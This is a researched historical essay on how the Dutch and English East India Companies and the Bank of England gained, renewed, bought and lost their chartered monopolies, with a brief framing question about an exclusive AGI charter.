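# How chartered trading and banking monopolies were renewed or ended, and what this implies for an exclusive AGI charter

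## What a chartered monopoly was and how its term could end

A chartered monopoly was a company or bank with the sole right, granted by a crown or legislature, to conduct a particular line of business. From the seventeenth to the nineteenth century, European rulers and parliaments, and later the United States Congress, used such grants to set up long-distance trade and large-scale banking. Charters created the Dutch and English East India Companies, the Hudson's Bay Company and the Bank of England.

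A charter is a grant that creates a corporation and sets out its rights and duties. The government that makes it is the grantor, and the company or bank that receives it is the holder. Many charters included an exclusive privilege, which barred everyone else from the same business. Many also had a term, a number of years for which the grantor guaranteed the charter or the privilege. Near the end of the term, the grantor could renew the grant on the same or different conditions, or let it lapse.

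### Why governments granted monopolies

Chartered monopolies were the usual way to organise trade with distant places in early modern England. *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart 2017) cites a count of twenty-eight chartered companies in foreign trade between 1555 and 1640, most of them with a monopoly over a particular region. Bogart explains that monopoly suited the monarch because it brought in extra customs revenue, gave the crown somebody to borrow from in an emergency, and helped it to govern at home and abroad. The East India Company also handed over a share of the prizes from captured ships and fought off other Europeans in Asia. In exchange, it could profit from a market closed to other English traders.

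Bogart also mentions, without relying on it, the more flattering explanation that a single company may have worked better than many small ones, because trade in Asia was violent, letters took months, and directors in London could barely supervise their employees. Adam Smith, the Scottish economist, accepted part of this in *The Wealth of Nations*, first published in 1776 and enlarged in 1784. He argued that joint-stock companies, whose shareholders pooled their capital under one set of directors, were more likely to keep forts and garrisons in repair than regulated companies, whose members each traded on their own account. Joint-stock directors had no private trade to favour and had a large common fund to spend.

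If a monopoly existed because distant trade needed it, we would expect the government to have ended it once the trade became safe and familiar, but if it existed because it served the treasury, we would expect renewal to have depended on the treasury's needs.

### What a charter contained

The English East India Company is a good example of a chartered monopoly. According to the chapter *The Constitution of the First English East India Company*, Elizabeth I made its London merchants a corporation on 31 December 1600. This let them own land, sue and be sued under a common name, use a common seal, and pass these rights on to their successors. A governor and twenty-four committee members, appointed each year, were to run the business.

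The exclusive privilege covered trade with all countries between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan for fifteen years from Christmas 1600. It excluded places already held by a friendly Christian ruler, unless that ruler consented. Any other English subject who traded in the area without the company's licence risked prison and the loss of ship and cargo. The company could also make by-laws and enforce them with fines or imprisonment.

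Elizabeth also made some concessions at the crown's expense. The company paid no export duties on its first four voyages, had six to twelve months' credit on import customs, and could take £30,000 in foreign silver out of the country on the first voyage. Finally, the crown could revoke the charter on two years' notice if the trade proved unprofitable to the realm, but was to renew it for another fifteen years if the trade proved beneficial.

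The Dutch company had wider powers. In 1602 the States-General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, gave it a twenty-one-year monopoly and the right to make war and peace, seize foreign ships, found colonies, build forts and coin money. The company swore an oath of fidelity, paid certain customs dues and had to show its accounts on demand. Elizabeth's merchants had no explicit authority to wage war or conduct diplomacy, which the commentary in *Charter of the East India Company* treats as a clear disadvantage against their Dutch rival. But companies could gain such powers later. Smith observed that those with a right to keep forts in distant countries had constantly made war and peace there, with or without express authority.

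### Three things that could end separately

A charter could therefore combine a corporation's legal existence, its exclusive privilege, and any governing powers it held. These often ended on different dates, so the phrase "the end of the charter" can be misleading.

The English East India Company lost its privileges one at a time. Parliament opened the India trade to private merchants in 1813. In 1833 it ended the company's last monopoly, over the China tea trade, but let the company keep its political and administrative duties in India, according to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*. The Crown took over the government of India after the rebellion of 1857–8, and Parliament dissolved the company only in 1874, about sixty years after it lost its India monopoly, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Fall of the East India Company*.

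Whether a corporation and its monopoly could end separately depended on the drafting. In 1698 Parliament chartered a new East India company in return for a loan of £2 million. The *East India Company Act 1697* (the official title carries the earlier year) provided that the corporations and their "Benefit of Trade" would cease together. By Smith's day the law had changed, and the company could continue as a corporation after its monopoly expired, trading to the East Indies alongside everybody else. The Bank of England's 1694 charter contained no monopoly of banking, so at that stage Parliament could end only the corporation.

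### How the term was written

The simplest term was a fixed number of years, such as the Dutch company's twenty-one, after which the privilege ended unless renewed.

Some charters instead guaranteed the holder a minimum term, after which the grantor could end the charter by giving notice. If the grantor did nothing, the charter continued. In *Paying for Privilege* (2003), a study of the Bank of England, the political scientist Lawrence Broz and the economist Richard Grossman call the first date on which the government could act the option date. The Bank's option date came after eleven years. Parliament renewed its charter nine times between 1694 and 1844, and after 1844 the Bank continued indefinitely without another renewal. Delay protects the holder of this kind of charter, but it hurts the holder of a fixed-term charter, who has to get a new grant before the deadline.

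Some grants had no end date, but the grantor could revoke them at will. In 1609 James I gave the East India Company the whole trade of Asia forever, unless he or his heirs judged it unprofitable to the monarchy or the realm. Because the king made that judgment, the grant gave the merchants less security than the eleven years guaranteed to the Bank of England.

The government also had to repay a loan before it could end some charters. Under section XX of the act that founded the Bank of England, which British History Online reproduces in full, Parliament could dissolve the Bank on twelve months' notice after 1 August 1705, but only if it repaid the £1.2 million that the Bank's subscribers had lent, with all arrears of interest. The Bank could not demand early repayment. Ending the new East India company of 1698 required three years' notice after 29 September 1711 and repayment of the whole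 £2 million loan.

These conditions combine, and a made-up case shows how. Suppose a parliament charters the Northern Bank on 1 January 1700, guarantees it for fifteen years and borrows £1 million from its shareholders. It may end the charter on three years' notice, once it has repaid the loan. The option date is 1 January 1715. If the parliament may give notice only from that day on, the charter cannot end before 1 January 1718. If it may give notice in advance, the charter can end on the option date itself, provided that the notice went out by 1 January 1712. Now suppose that the parliament gives notice as early as it can but does not find the £1 million until June 1720. The Northern Bank lasts until June 1720. Put generally:

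earliest end = the latest of (option date; date of notice + notice period; date of repayment)

Charters differed on whether notice could be given before the option date. The Bank of England's twelve months' notice could be given only after 1 August 1705, so its charter could not end before August 1706, a year after the option date. Parliament allowed advance notice when it extended the East India Company's monopoly in 1793. The preamble in vLex's *East India Company Act 1793* provides for a term of twenty years from 1 March 1794, which could be ended "at or after" its expiry on three years' notice "previously given".

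Parliament used that clause in April 1811. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, reports that the Commons agreed to tell the company that the public would pay off the remaining £1,207,559 15s. of its debt on 10 April 1814. The Speaker was to write to the directors on 10 April 1811, exactly three years earlier. Parliament could still renew the charter after giving notice. One member, Thomas Creevey, pointed out in the same debate that William Pitt had given the company notice in 1791 and that Parliament had renewed its charter in 1793. A government that wanted to keep its options open had to give notice whatever it planned to do next, and the notice period also gave the two sides time to bargain.

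Broz and Grossman argue that the Bank's charter had a fixed term, even though both sides expected to go on dealing with each other, because neither could see far enough ahead to write a permanent contract. The government did not know when the next war would come or what it would cost, and nobody knew how much the Bank's privileges would be worth. Renegotiating the charter let the government ask for more money and the Bank ask for protection against new competitors. Broz and Grossman also point out that Parliament was sovereign and could have altered or abolished the Bank by statute at almost any time. The guaranteed term was therefore a promise, and its value depended on how far investors trusted the legislature to keep it.

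### Adam Smith's case for a temporary monopoly

Adam Smith thought a chartered monopoly could be reasonable for a while, though he is best known as an opponent of monopolies. He was harsh about the East India Company, which in 1784 was again asking the government to save it from bankruptcy.

Smith argued that merchants who open a trade with a remote country at their own risk and expense undertake a "dangerous and expensive experiment" from which the public later benefits. He thought the easiest way for the state to repay them was to grant them, if they succeeded, a monopoly of the trade for a certain number of years. He defended this on the same principles as the monopolies that states grant to the inventor of a new machine or the author of a new book.

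The comparison with patents also implies that the monopoly should end when its term expires, since the merchants have by then been compensated for their risk. Smith wanted the government to take over any forts at that point, pay the company their value, and open the trade to every subject. Renewal therefore needs its own justification, because merchants who inherit an established trade have not repeated the experiment that earned the first grant.

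Adam Smith argued that a perpetual monopoly taxes everyone else in two ways, by making them pay more for goods than they would under free trade and by excluding them from a business that many might have found profitable. He thought shareholders gained little from this, because most of the money was lost to the carelessness and embezzlement of the company's employees. Directors managing other people's money watch over it less carefully than partners watch over their own. Dividends seldom exceeded the ordinary profit of open trades and often fell well below it. Smith wrote that joint-stock companies had commonly mismanaged foreign trade without a monopoly, and that with one "they have both mismanaged and confined it."

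Adam Smith cited the French economist Morellet's list of fifty-five joint-stock companies for foreign trade that had failed since 1600 despite their exclusive privileges. Smith thought two or three entries were mistaken, and he knew of several failures that Morellet had missed. The list is good evidence that a monopoly was not enough to make a company succeed, but poor evidence that monopoly caused the failures, since it includes no companies without one for comparison.

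The East India Company replied in 1730, when Parliament was considering a proposal to open the trade, that competition from rival traders around 1700 had sent prices up sharply in India and down sharply in England, leaving no profit for anyone. Smith doubted that English buyers could have moved prices much in a market as vast as India's. He was happy to accept low prices in England, because he thought the public should want cheap goods.

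The forts are a harder case for Smith's argument, because they cost money every year and the need for them does not end with the charter's term. He answered that the state should run them, and gave Gibraltar as an example of a garrison the government had never neglected. That answer may have been fair by 1784, but it would have been less convincing in 1600, when the crown wanted a company partly for help with governing at a distance.

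Smith also believed that a joint-stock company could not last long in foreign trade without a monopoly, because private merchants were quicker and more careful. He expected the East India Company to tire of the trade soon after losing its privilege, even though it had a legal right to continue. If he was right, a trading company's survival depended on renewal, and it would fight hard to get it. He considered banking an exception because its operations could follow strict rules. Many joint-stock banks in Europe did well with no exclusive privilege, so a bank had a better chance of surviving the loss of one.

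Some proposals would give a single international body the sole right to develop the most advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Such a grant would raise the same questions worth asking about each of the older charters: who could end it, what ending it cost, who gained from renewal, and who organised against it.

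## The Dutch East India Company, 1602 to 1799

The States General kept renewing the fixed-term charter of the Dutch East India Company (VOC) for almost two hundred years. The first charter entitled investors to take their money back in 1612, before the charter expired, but the States General let the directors ignore this provision.

### The merger of 1602

From 1595, merchants in Amsterdam, Zeeland and Rotterdam traded with Asia through companies that each lasted for a single voyage. When the ships came home, the directors sold the cargo, shared out the proceeds and invited investors to join the next expedition. One expedition that returned in 1599 made a profit of 399% (de Jongh, 2010, *Shareholder Activism at the Dutch East India Company 1622*). As more companies joined the trade, competition between them raised spice prices in Asia and lowered them at home.

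The merchants had their own reasons to merge, but the government made them do it. The Dutch Republic was at war with the king of Spain and Portugal, and Johan van Oldenbarnevelt, the leading politician in Holland, wanted one company strong enough to fight in Asia. According to the Nationaal Archief's *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*, the Zeeland merchants held out because they feared Amsterdam would dominate, and gave way only after Prince Maurits, the stadholder, intervened. The old companies became six local chambers. Amsterdam ran half of the business but had only eight of the seventeen seats on the central board, the Heren XVII.

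The States General issued the charter on 20 March 1602. Anyone who broke the company's monopoly risked losing ship and cargo. *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (Reynders and Gerritsen, 2009) gives the price of the charter as 25,000 pounds of forty groats, or 25,000 guilders. That was about 0.4% of the 6.4 million guilders that investors subscribed, and the States General invested it in the company's first ten-year account, at the same risk as other investors' money. The States General evidently wanted the company as a weapon against Spain more than as a source of cash.

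The charter also gave the authorities a good deal of control. The States General could settle any important question on which the board disagreed, and provincial or city governments chose new directors from lists of three candidates that the sitting directors drew up. Directors served for life, and shareholders had no vote.

### How the directors escaped the accounting of 1612

Investors had committed their money for only ten of the charter's twenty-one years. In 1612 the directors were to present full accounts, and any investor could then withdraw. *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2012) explains that the founders meant to wind up the business at that point and invite subscriptions to a successor, which would hold the monopoly for the second half of its term. Investors could therefore expect to get their capital back with a share of any profit,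 and then decide whether to invest again. Investors in the old companies had made that choice after every voyage, which gave directors a reason to treat them well.

The company planned to pay for each new fleet with the cargoes that earlier ones brought back. But it kept ships in Asia to fight, and the average tour of duty grew to more than three years. By 1609 the war was costing the company over 400,000 guilders a year. In 1608 and 1609 together it could send out only three small ships.

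Cornelis Matelieff, who had commanded the second fleet, came home in 1608 and told the directors and the government that the company needed a permanent base in Asia. He saw that the liquidation due in 1612 made this hard to finance. Existing investors had no reason to pay for forts that would be of little value to them by then, and new investors would not join a successor company that had no secure position overseas. He advised the States General to ignore the liquidation.

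Isaac Le Maire, a large shareholder who had left the board in 1605, petitioned Van Oldenbarnevelt against this in 1609. He argued that it would be illegal and unfair, and that nobody would trust the company with new money afterwards. When the petition failed, he and some partners sold shares they did not own, hoping to buy them later at a lower price. If the price fell below the original subscription, investors might all ask for their money in 1612 and bring the company down. The price did fall, from 212% of the subscription in 1607 to 126% in 1609, but the authorities, at the directors' request, banned this kind of selling. Le Maire had an interest in the outcome because he wanted to trade with Asia himself, but he was right about what the charter said.

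The directors then tried to buy off the other shareholders. Between 1610 and 1612 they announced dividends totalling 162.5% of the original investment, which equalled the investment plus ten years of simple interest at 6.25% a year. This let them claim that they owed nobody anything. They did not have the cash, so they offered most of the dividends in spices, valued at the company's own prices. Many shareholders refused the spices and had to wait for their money, in some cases until 1616.

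Meanwhile the directors asked the States General to excuse them from the accounting, because they feared that investors would rush to withdraw once they saw the books. The States General resisted at first, asking for full accounts of the first ten years, annual accounts after that, and places at board meetings for shareholder representatives. They got none of this, and in July 1612 they allowed the company to skip the liquidation. *An Admiralty for Asia* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker 2010) puts the decisive step later, in November 1613, when the States General let the company carry on without presenting accounts because they did not want to weaken it further.

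Shareholders could still sell their shares to somebody else, and the directors argued that this was a sufficient way to leave. But a sale did not reduce the company's capital, so the directors lost nothing when investors sold. If a thousand investors had withdrawn their capital in 1612, the directors would have had to repay them and then persuade others to replace the money.

The investors still made money. De Jongh puts their return over the whole first charter at about 7.5% a year, once the spices are fairly valued, while short-term interest rates fell from about 8% to 5.5%. But they lost their only way of disciplining the directors. Gelderblom and colleagues argue that the company, in turn, could no longer raise new share capital, because investors who had seen one promise broken would want firm guarantees before they trusted another.

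Matelieff's point about the forts was a good reason to negotiate new terms with the shareholders. But the shareholders were not a party to the charter, which was a contract between the directors and the States General. Both parties wanted to drop the clause that protected the shareholders, and nobody else had the power to defend it.

### The shareholders' revolt of 1622 and 1623

The first charter was due to run out at the end of 1622. In 1620 the directors paid a dividend of 37.5% to keep shareholders quiet. They had still not presented any accounts when they asked the States General to extend the charter for another fifty years. Shareholders with almost 40% of the capital protested in angry, mostly anonymous pamphlets.

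The pamphleteers wanted the accounts before any renewal, arguing that once the directors had their new charter, they would find ways to put off the audit forever. They also accused directors of buying silk from the company at a third below what merchants would have paid, and of trading shares on inside information. Directors earned a 1% commission on the cost of fitting out ships, so they made more money when the company spent more. These charges came from bitter opponents, but the directors' replies were weak. They denied abusing their position and pointed out that the charter did not forbid them to trade with the company, but they did not deny dealing in its shares.

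The protesters held up as a better model the English East India Company, whose members elected their directors every year. They asked for directors to retire in rotation, for large shareholders to nominate the replacements, and for a committee of shareholders to inspect the books. One pamphlet went further and proposed that the state run the wars and maintain the forts, leaving merchants to trade.

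The charter's approaching expiry gave the protesters a chance to press their demands but little to threaten with, because neither they nor the government wanted the company wound up. The government was using it to fight a war. Most of the protesters' leverage came from the Dutch West India Company, a new company for trade with the Americas that was looking for investors in the same months. The protesters urged people not to subscribe, and the money came in slowly.

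The seven provinces were divided. Holland, where many directors were also mayors or town councillors, banned one of the pamphlets and offered 400 guilders for the name of its author or printer. It also barred the protesters from suing over their rights under the old charter. Other provinces were more sympathetic to them. On 22 December 1622 the States General renewed the charter for twenty-one years from 1623, before the two sides had reached any agreement, and amended it again in March 1623.

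On paper the shareholders won a good deal:

- The directors had to present the overdue accounts in public, and auditors chosen by the large shareholders could check them against the underlying documents.
- Directors would serve limited terms, and large shareholders would help to nominate their successors.
- Directors could buy from the company only at fixed prices or at public auction, and needed official approval to sell to it.
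- They lost their commission on the cost of fitting out ships.
- Nine large shareholders, the Heren IX, could attend the central board's meetings, read its correspondence with Asia and give advice.

But the Heren IX had no vote on the board. Six of the seven provinces supported the protesters' request for one, but Holland blocked it. City governments in Holland still made the final choice of directors, and the officials who had to approve a director's sales to the company were often directors themselves. In Amsterdam the directors invited only friendly shareholders to the meeting that chose the city's members of the Heren IX. The limits on directors' terms soon went unenforced, and most directors served until they died.

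The audit went much as the pamphlets had predicted. The Amsterdam directors delayed it, refused access to the books, and in 1624 took the books away and declared the matter closed. The States General stopped pressing them in 1625 because it needed the company's help in disputes with England and France. The protest faded, and shareholders soon had less to complain about as the company's profits grew. Oversight improved somewhat from 1647, when, according to the Nationaal Archief, the directors began accounting for the company's finances every four years to both shareholders and a committee of the States General.

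### The later renewals and their price

Later renewals became bargaining among the provinces and cities whose support the company needed. When the charter came up for renewal around 1642, Haarlem and Leiden each secured a director's seat in the Amsterdam chamber, and other places also gained seats. The seats gave influence and patronage to the local elites who filled them. In wartime the States General sometimes also asked the company for money or naval help. Until late in the eighteenth century, nobody used a renewal to question how the company behaved in Asia.

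The date and price of the 1640s renewal are uncertain. The Nationaal Archief dates it to 1642, but according to About the North's *Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*, a page on a popular history website, the company paid the States General 1.5 million guilders in 1647 for a charter that ran until 1672. The later date is plausible as the end of a long negotiation, because new rules on directors' pay and on accounting also date from 1647, and Haarlem and Leiden could take their seats only in 1648. The payment needs better support than one popular website. If the figure is right, the price was sixty times what the company paid in 1602. The West India Company was seeking a merger with the VOC in the same decade, so the money may also have helped to keep the two apart, though only the timing suggests this.

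The next renewal can be dated more firmly. The Short-Title Catalogue Netherlands entry for *Octroy, by de hoog mogende heeren Staten Generael*, a printed edition of the charter, records extensions up to and including 1700 and an issue date of 17 February 1665. Gouda obtained a seat in the Amsterdam chamber that year. The encyclopedia article *The East Indies* describes the charter as continuously renewed until the end of 1799.

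| Grant | Term | What the company or its directors gave | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1602 | 21 years from 1602 | 25,000 guilders, which the States General invested in the company | Reynders and Gerritsen |
| 1622–23 | 21 years from 1623 | Accounts, shareholder oversight and limits on directors' dealings | De Jongh |
| 1642–47 | Until 1672 (tentative) | Directors' seats for several cities and provinces; 1.5 million guilders (tentative) | Nationaal Archief; About the North for the term and the money |
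| 1665 | Until the end of 1700 | A seat for Gouda, granted in the same year | Short-Title Catalogue Netherlands; Nationaal Archief for the seat |
| Renewals after 1700 | Until 31 December 1799 in all | Sometimes money or naval support in wartime | *The East Indies*; Nationaal Archief for the payments |

### What ended the company

The company's finances weakened long before it collapsed. For much of the seventeenth century it made a profit by trading between Asian ports, but throughout the eighteenth its Asian business lost money every year, and sales in the Netherlands had to cover the losses. According to figures from the Nationaal Archief, between 1640 and 1700 the company spent 370 million guilders on ships and on the money and goods it sent to Asia, and sold the return cargoes for 577 million. Between 1700 and 1795 it spent 1,608 million and sold the cargoes for 1,633 million. The surplus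 before dividends fell from 207 million guilders over 60 years to 25 million over 95 years.

A business like that could not survive a long interruption. After war with Britain broke out in 1780, the return fleets stopped and the company had almost nothing to auction. It lost its credit and fell deep into debt. The war ended in 1784, but the company could now keep going only with government support. It had taken public money before, including a subsidy that reached 300,000 guilders a year by 1615, but that money had helped pay for a war the state wanted it to fight. In 1786 the States of Holland used the company's weakness to add six directors to the Amsterdam chamber, who were to reform the business in Asia.

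French troops invaded in 1795 and the old Republic fell. On 24 December that year, the States General dismissed the directors with effect from 1 March 1796 and handed the company to a state committee of twenty-one members. This nationalised the company almost four years before its charter ended. *The East Indies* says the charter lapsed on 31 December 1799, while the Nationaal Archief says the government revoked it the next day.

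Insolvency ended the VOC as an independent company, and the expiry of its charter was a formality. By 1799 the state both granted the charter and managed the company, so no separate holder remained to ask for a renewal. A twenty-year extension in 1795 would not have restored the company's credit or kept its directors in office. The revolution makes this conclusion a little less certain, because the new regime might have removed the directors even from a solvent company, since they belonged to the urban elites that had governed the old Republic. But a solvent company would have had something to bargain with, as it had at every earlier renewal.

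## The English East India Company, 1600 to 1781

The English East India Company had more trouble keeping its monopoly than the Dutch company did, because English rulers repeatedly licensed its rivals. In 1698 it lost the monopoly to a syndicate that offered the government a bigger loan. It recovered the trade by merging with the syndicate's company, then bought a series of extensions from Parliament, which kept its promises better than the kings had.

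### Royal licences and the grant "for ever"

James I could have ended Elizabeth I's grant to the company on two years' notice. Instead, in 1604 he licensed Sir Edward Michelborne to trade with China, Japan, Korea and Cambodia, under a license that purported to override every earlier grant. Bogart (2015) points out in *'There can be no Partnership with the King'* that Michelborne's patron was the Lord Treasurer. The voyage made little money, but a historian Bogart quotes judged that Michelborne's piracies damaged the company's reputation in Asia for years.

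The company wanted a stronger charter, and in 1609 James granted it the whole trade for ever. In 1617 he got round this charter too, by using his position as king of Scotland to charter a Scottish East India Company under the Scottish seal, which left the English charter untouched. The English company and the Levant Company, which traded with Turkey, had to buy out the Scottish promoters.

James and his son Charles I also tried to become investors. The company refused James in 1624 on the grounds that any partnership with a king would end with the crown owning everything. In 1628 it refused Charles, who had offered royal protection in return for a fifth of its stock and profits. In 1635 Charles licensed a rival syndicate, the Courteen Association, and took £10,000 of its stock. When the company protested, he replied that Courteen's ships were going on a voyage of discovery, and that the company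 had neglected to make discoveries and settlements of its own. Courteen's men seized several Indian ships, and Indian governments responded by confiscating the East India Company's goods and imprisoning its agents.

The grant of 1609 gave so little protection because the king could easily break it. He had no debt to repay first and needed nobody else's consent. He did not even have to use his power to declare the trade unprofitable, because he could license a rival and leave the charter formally in force.

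The later grants ran for limited periods but were safer, because Parliament made them by statute, which a king could not undo alone, and the government usually had to repay a large debt before it could end the privilege. These two conditions mattered more than the fixed term. Elizabeth's charter also had a fixed term, and James had ignored the charter within four years.

### Loans and gifts, 1641 to 1688

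In 1641 Charles I, short of money during his quarrel with Parliament, took the company's stock of pepper, worth £63,283, as a forced loan. The company never recovered about half of that sum. The republican governments that followed also wanted loans. In 1649 a group of interlopers lent the Council of State £4,000 and the company lent it £6,000. The Council then recommended that the two merge. The company lent another £50,000 in 1655 and received a new charter in 1657. A year later Richard Cromwell, the new head of state, licensed another interloper. When the monarchy returned in 1660, the company lost both its charter and the money it had lent since 1655.

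The company did better under Charles II. It gave him silver plate worth about £3,000, obtained a new charter, and lent him £120,000 in 1666–67 and another £150,000 in 1676–78. In 1681 a group of interlopers raised £1 million for a rival company. The governor, Josiah Child, gave the king 10,000 guineas and promised the same every New Year's Day, and Charles turned the rivals down. *The Government of India* records that the Lord Chief Justice also found for the company in its case against Thomas Sandys, who had traded to the East Indies without a licence. The company's share price rose to 95% of its Dutch counterpart's.

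Child had tied the company closely to the king, which some of its directors disliked. Thomas Papillon and others who favoured the Whigs, the party more suspicious of royal power, sold their shares, left the company and became its most dangerous opponents.

### How the company lost its monopoly in 1698

The Glorious Revolution of 1688–89 put William III on the throne and gave Parliament more power. Papillon's group had many friends in the new House of Commons, and in 1690 it raised £180,000 to campaign against the company. In 1692 the group asked William to dissolve the company and charter another. He told the two sides to reach an agreement, and the company offered stock to half of the group. The rest held out for voting rules that would remove Child. They also wanted the company liquidated after twenty-one years, followed by a new subscription, much as the Dutch charter had promised for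 1612. An anonymous writer on the company's side answered that nobody could force a shareholder to sell stock, any more than they could force a landowner to sell part of a large estate.

In February 1693 the Commons resolved to ask King William to dissolve the company on three years' warning. A tract of the time, which Linguistic DNA reproduces, says the company's charter reserved this power. William issued new charters instead. According to *The Government of India*, these also allowed the crown to end the grant on three years' warning, and limited the joint stock to twenty-one years.

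The company then made the mistake of taking legal action against interlopers. Petitions against it reached the Commons, and the House resolved that all English subjects had an equal right to trade to the East Indies unless an act of Parliament prohibited it. The company's monopoly rested only on royal charters. In the spring of 1695 the Commons began to investigate bribery, and witnesses supported the allegation that the company had spent more than £200,000 to win over the king and members of Parliament. Bogart and Del Angel (2019), in *Monarchs, institutional change, and the trade of the English East India Company*, put its net assets that year at a little over £1 million, so the alleged spending was almost a fifth of that.

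The courts had not destroyed the monopoly. Pettigrew and Van Cleve show in *Parting Companies* that after the Revolution the company could still sue interlopers for damages and make suspected ones post a costly bond before they left England. But these powers were useless if Parliament gave the trade to someone else.

In 1697 the government spent £7.9 million, largely because of the Nine Years' War against France, and collected only £3.3 million in taxes. William expected a loan from the company. The company offered £500,000 at 4% interest, according to Bogart (2017), though Bogart and Del Angel put the sum at £700,000. A rival syndicate, backed by Charles Montagu, the Whig Chancellor of the Exchequer, offered £2 million at 8% in return for the exclusive trade. The king and Parliament accepted the syndicate's offer.

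The syndicate's loan cost the government £160,000 a year in interest, compared with £20,000 for the company's loan, so the extra £1.5 million cost more than 9% a year. The government evidently cared more about the size of the loan than the interest rate. The old company would have struggled to match an offer of nearly twice its net assets, although it could have tried to raise new capital, as its rivals were doing.

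The resulting act, which British History Online reproduces, paid the interest from duties on salt and stamped paper. It gave the subscribers the sole trade from 29 September 1698, provided they had subscribed at least half of the £2 million by then. Each could trade separately, up to the value of his own stock every year, or join with others in a joint-stock company. The old company could continue trading until 29 September 1701, which matched the three years' warning in its charter, but it had to share the market with a competitor in the meantime. The act also let any corporation except the Bank of England subscribe, so the old company could invest in the new venture.

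Bogart suggests that the government might have accepted the old company's offer if the deficit had been smaller. His figures seem to count against this, since they show revenue slightly above spending again in 1698. However, the act set money aside for army and navy services already performed, so the government still had war bills to pay after the deficit ended.

### The party test

The Whigs won a majority in the Commons in 1695 and in the ministry by 1696. Bogart argues that the company lost its protection as a result, because its supporters were mostly Tories, the rival party. To test the link between party and support for the company, he searched the published biographies of every MP for those who had spoken, made a motion or counted votes for or against it. He recorded each MP at most once per side in each session, then compared the parties of supporters and opponents.

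| Parliaments | Majority party | Members of the majority among those acting for the company | Members of the majority among those acting against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1690–95 | Tory | 30 of 51 (59%) | 20 of 84 (24%) |
| 1695–1700 | Whig | 7 of 31 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |
| 1701 | Tory | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The differences for 1690–95 and 1695–1700 are hard to attribute to chance. The standard statistical test probably overstates their certainty, because it treats each appearance by an MP as independent, and one MP could appear in several sessions. The table also covers only members who did something the biographies mention, so it leaves out most MPs, who simply voted.

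The parties took different sides, but this does not show that party decided the outcome. In the session of 1697–98, when the company lost to a rival syndicate, twelve MPs acted for it and ten against. The company had also survived more than two years of a Whig majority before the syndicate offered £2 million. The change of party probably gave the syndicate a hearing, and the money gave ministers a reason to choose it.

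### From rivalry to merger

The old company used its remaining years to obstruct the new one's trade and to get several of its men elected to Parliament. In 1701 the Tories regained a slight majority, and the two companies negotiated a merger, which they signed in 1702. A joint committee managed the trade for the next seven years, but the two sides continued to quarrel.

The government's need for another war loan helped to finish the merger. In 1708, *An Act for assuring to the English company trading to the East-Indies* promised the company a longer time in its "fund and trade" in return for an interest-free loan of £1.2 million. British History Online's *Minute Book* (1952) records that by September the Treasury had read a demand for money for the forces abroad and was already spending what remained of the third instalment of £200,000. That month the Lord Treasurer, Sidney Godolphin, settled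 the terms of the union, and the United Company began in 1709.

The merger restored a single monopoly just over ten years after Parliament had taken it from the old company. The interlopers had wanted the monopoly for themselves and had never asked for open trade. Once they had it, they could gain more by sharing it with the old company than by competing.

### Five bargains with Parliament

The government now owed the United Company £3.2 million, made up of the syndicate's £2 million and the new £1.2 million. It still paid £160,000 a year, so the average interest rate had fallen from 8% to 5%. The government guaranteed the monopoly for at least eighteen years. After that it could end the monopoly on three years' notice, once it had repaid the whole debt.

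Parliament extended this guarantee four times by 1781. Bogart's two accounts sometimes give different dates for the same extension, such as 1780 and 1783 for the one agreed in 1744. This is probably because of the three-year notice period, with notice possible from 1780 and the monopoly able to end in 1783 at the earliest. The preamble in vLex's copy of the 1793 act supports this explanation, since the new term began in March 1794, three years after the 1791 date Bogart gives for the previous term.

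| Bargain | What the company gave | Option date | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1709 | £1.2 million lent without interest | About 1726 | About 15 |
| 1712 | No payment recorded | 1733 | About 7 |
| 1730 | £200,000, and lower interest on the government's debt | 1766 | 33 |
| 1744 | £1 million lent at 3% | 1780 | 14 |
| 1781 | £400,000, and three-quarters of any dividend above 8% | 1791 | 11 |

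In 1730 the company faced its only serious competitor in this series. Merchants from London, Bristol and Liverpool proposed a new company that would control the trade but license anyone to take part for a fee. They offered to pay off the government's £3.2 million debt in five instalments by 1735 and to charge less interest. This would have met the repayment condition without the government having to find the money. A large debt protects a monopolist when the government is short of funds, but much less so if a rival can refinance it.

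The Commons rejected the petition by 223 votes to 138. The company had lobbied hard and had the support of Robert Walpole, the prime minister, but it also had to pay £200,000 outright and accept a cut in the interest on the government's debt to it, from £160,000 a year to £128,000. The rivals' challenge therefore saved the government £32,000 a year in interest, although they got none of the trade.

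The 1744 bargain came twenty-two years before the option date. Britain was at war again, and Bogart describes the company as forced to lend £1 million. But the company also received fourteen more years of monopoly, so it may have been buying the extension as much as giving in to pressure.

The last bargain was the hardest to reach. The prime minister, Lord North, needed money for the American war and first proposed a loan of £2 million. By 1779 he had lowered the request to £1.4 million, and when the company still refused, he threatened to end its charter. In 1781 he gave up the demand for a large loan and settled for a single payment of £400,000, which the company did not pay in full, and a share of high dividends.

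North's threat was weak partly because, as Bogart emphasises, the company was paying for an army in India against the French and the parliamentary opposition had rallied to its side. Repayment may have been another obstacle. If the loan of 1744 carried the same condition as the earlier ones, North would have had to find £4.2 million to end the monopoly, during a war he could not easily pay for.

### Why the monopoly became secure

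Bogart finds that after 1744 governments honoured each guarantee of the trading privilege and renegotiated it only when its term was running out, in 1781, 1793 and 1813. He treats this as an early sign of the rule of law for privileged organisations, and attributes it to political stability and the government's growing ability to tax and borrow.

His 2015 paper sets out the reasoning as an auction. The company and an interloper each offer the ruler money, and the ruler protects the monopoly if

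f(interloper's offer + G) − F ≤ f(company's offer + G) + C

Here G is tax revenue, F is what the ruler loses by breaking the charter, and C is the value of the company's political support. The function f measures how much the ruler values money. It flattens as the total rises because an extra pound matters less to a richer government. Higher tax revenue, stronger law or closer political ties therefore let the company keep its monopoly for a smaller payment. In 1697 the syndicate outbid the company by £1.5 million, about 45% of that year's taxes. In 1750 the same sum would have been about 21% of government revenue.

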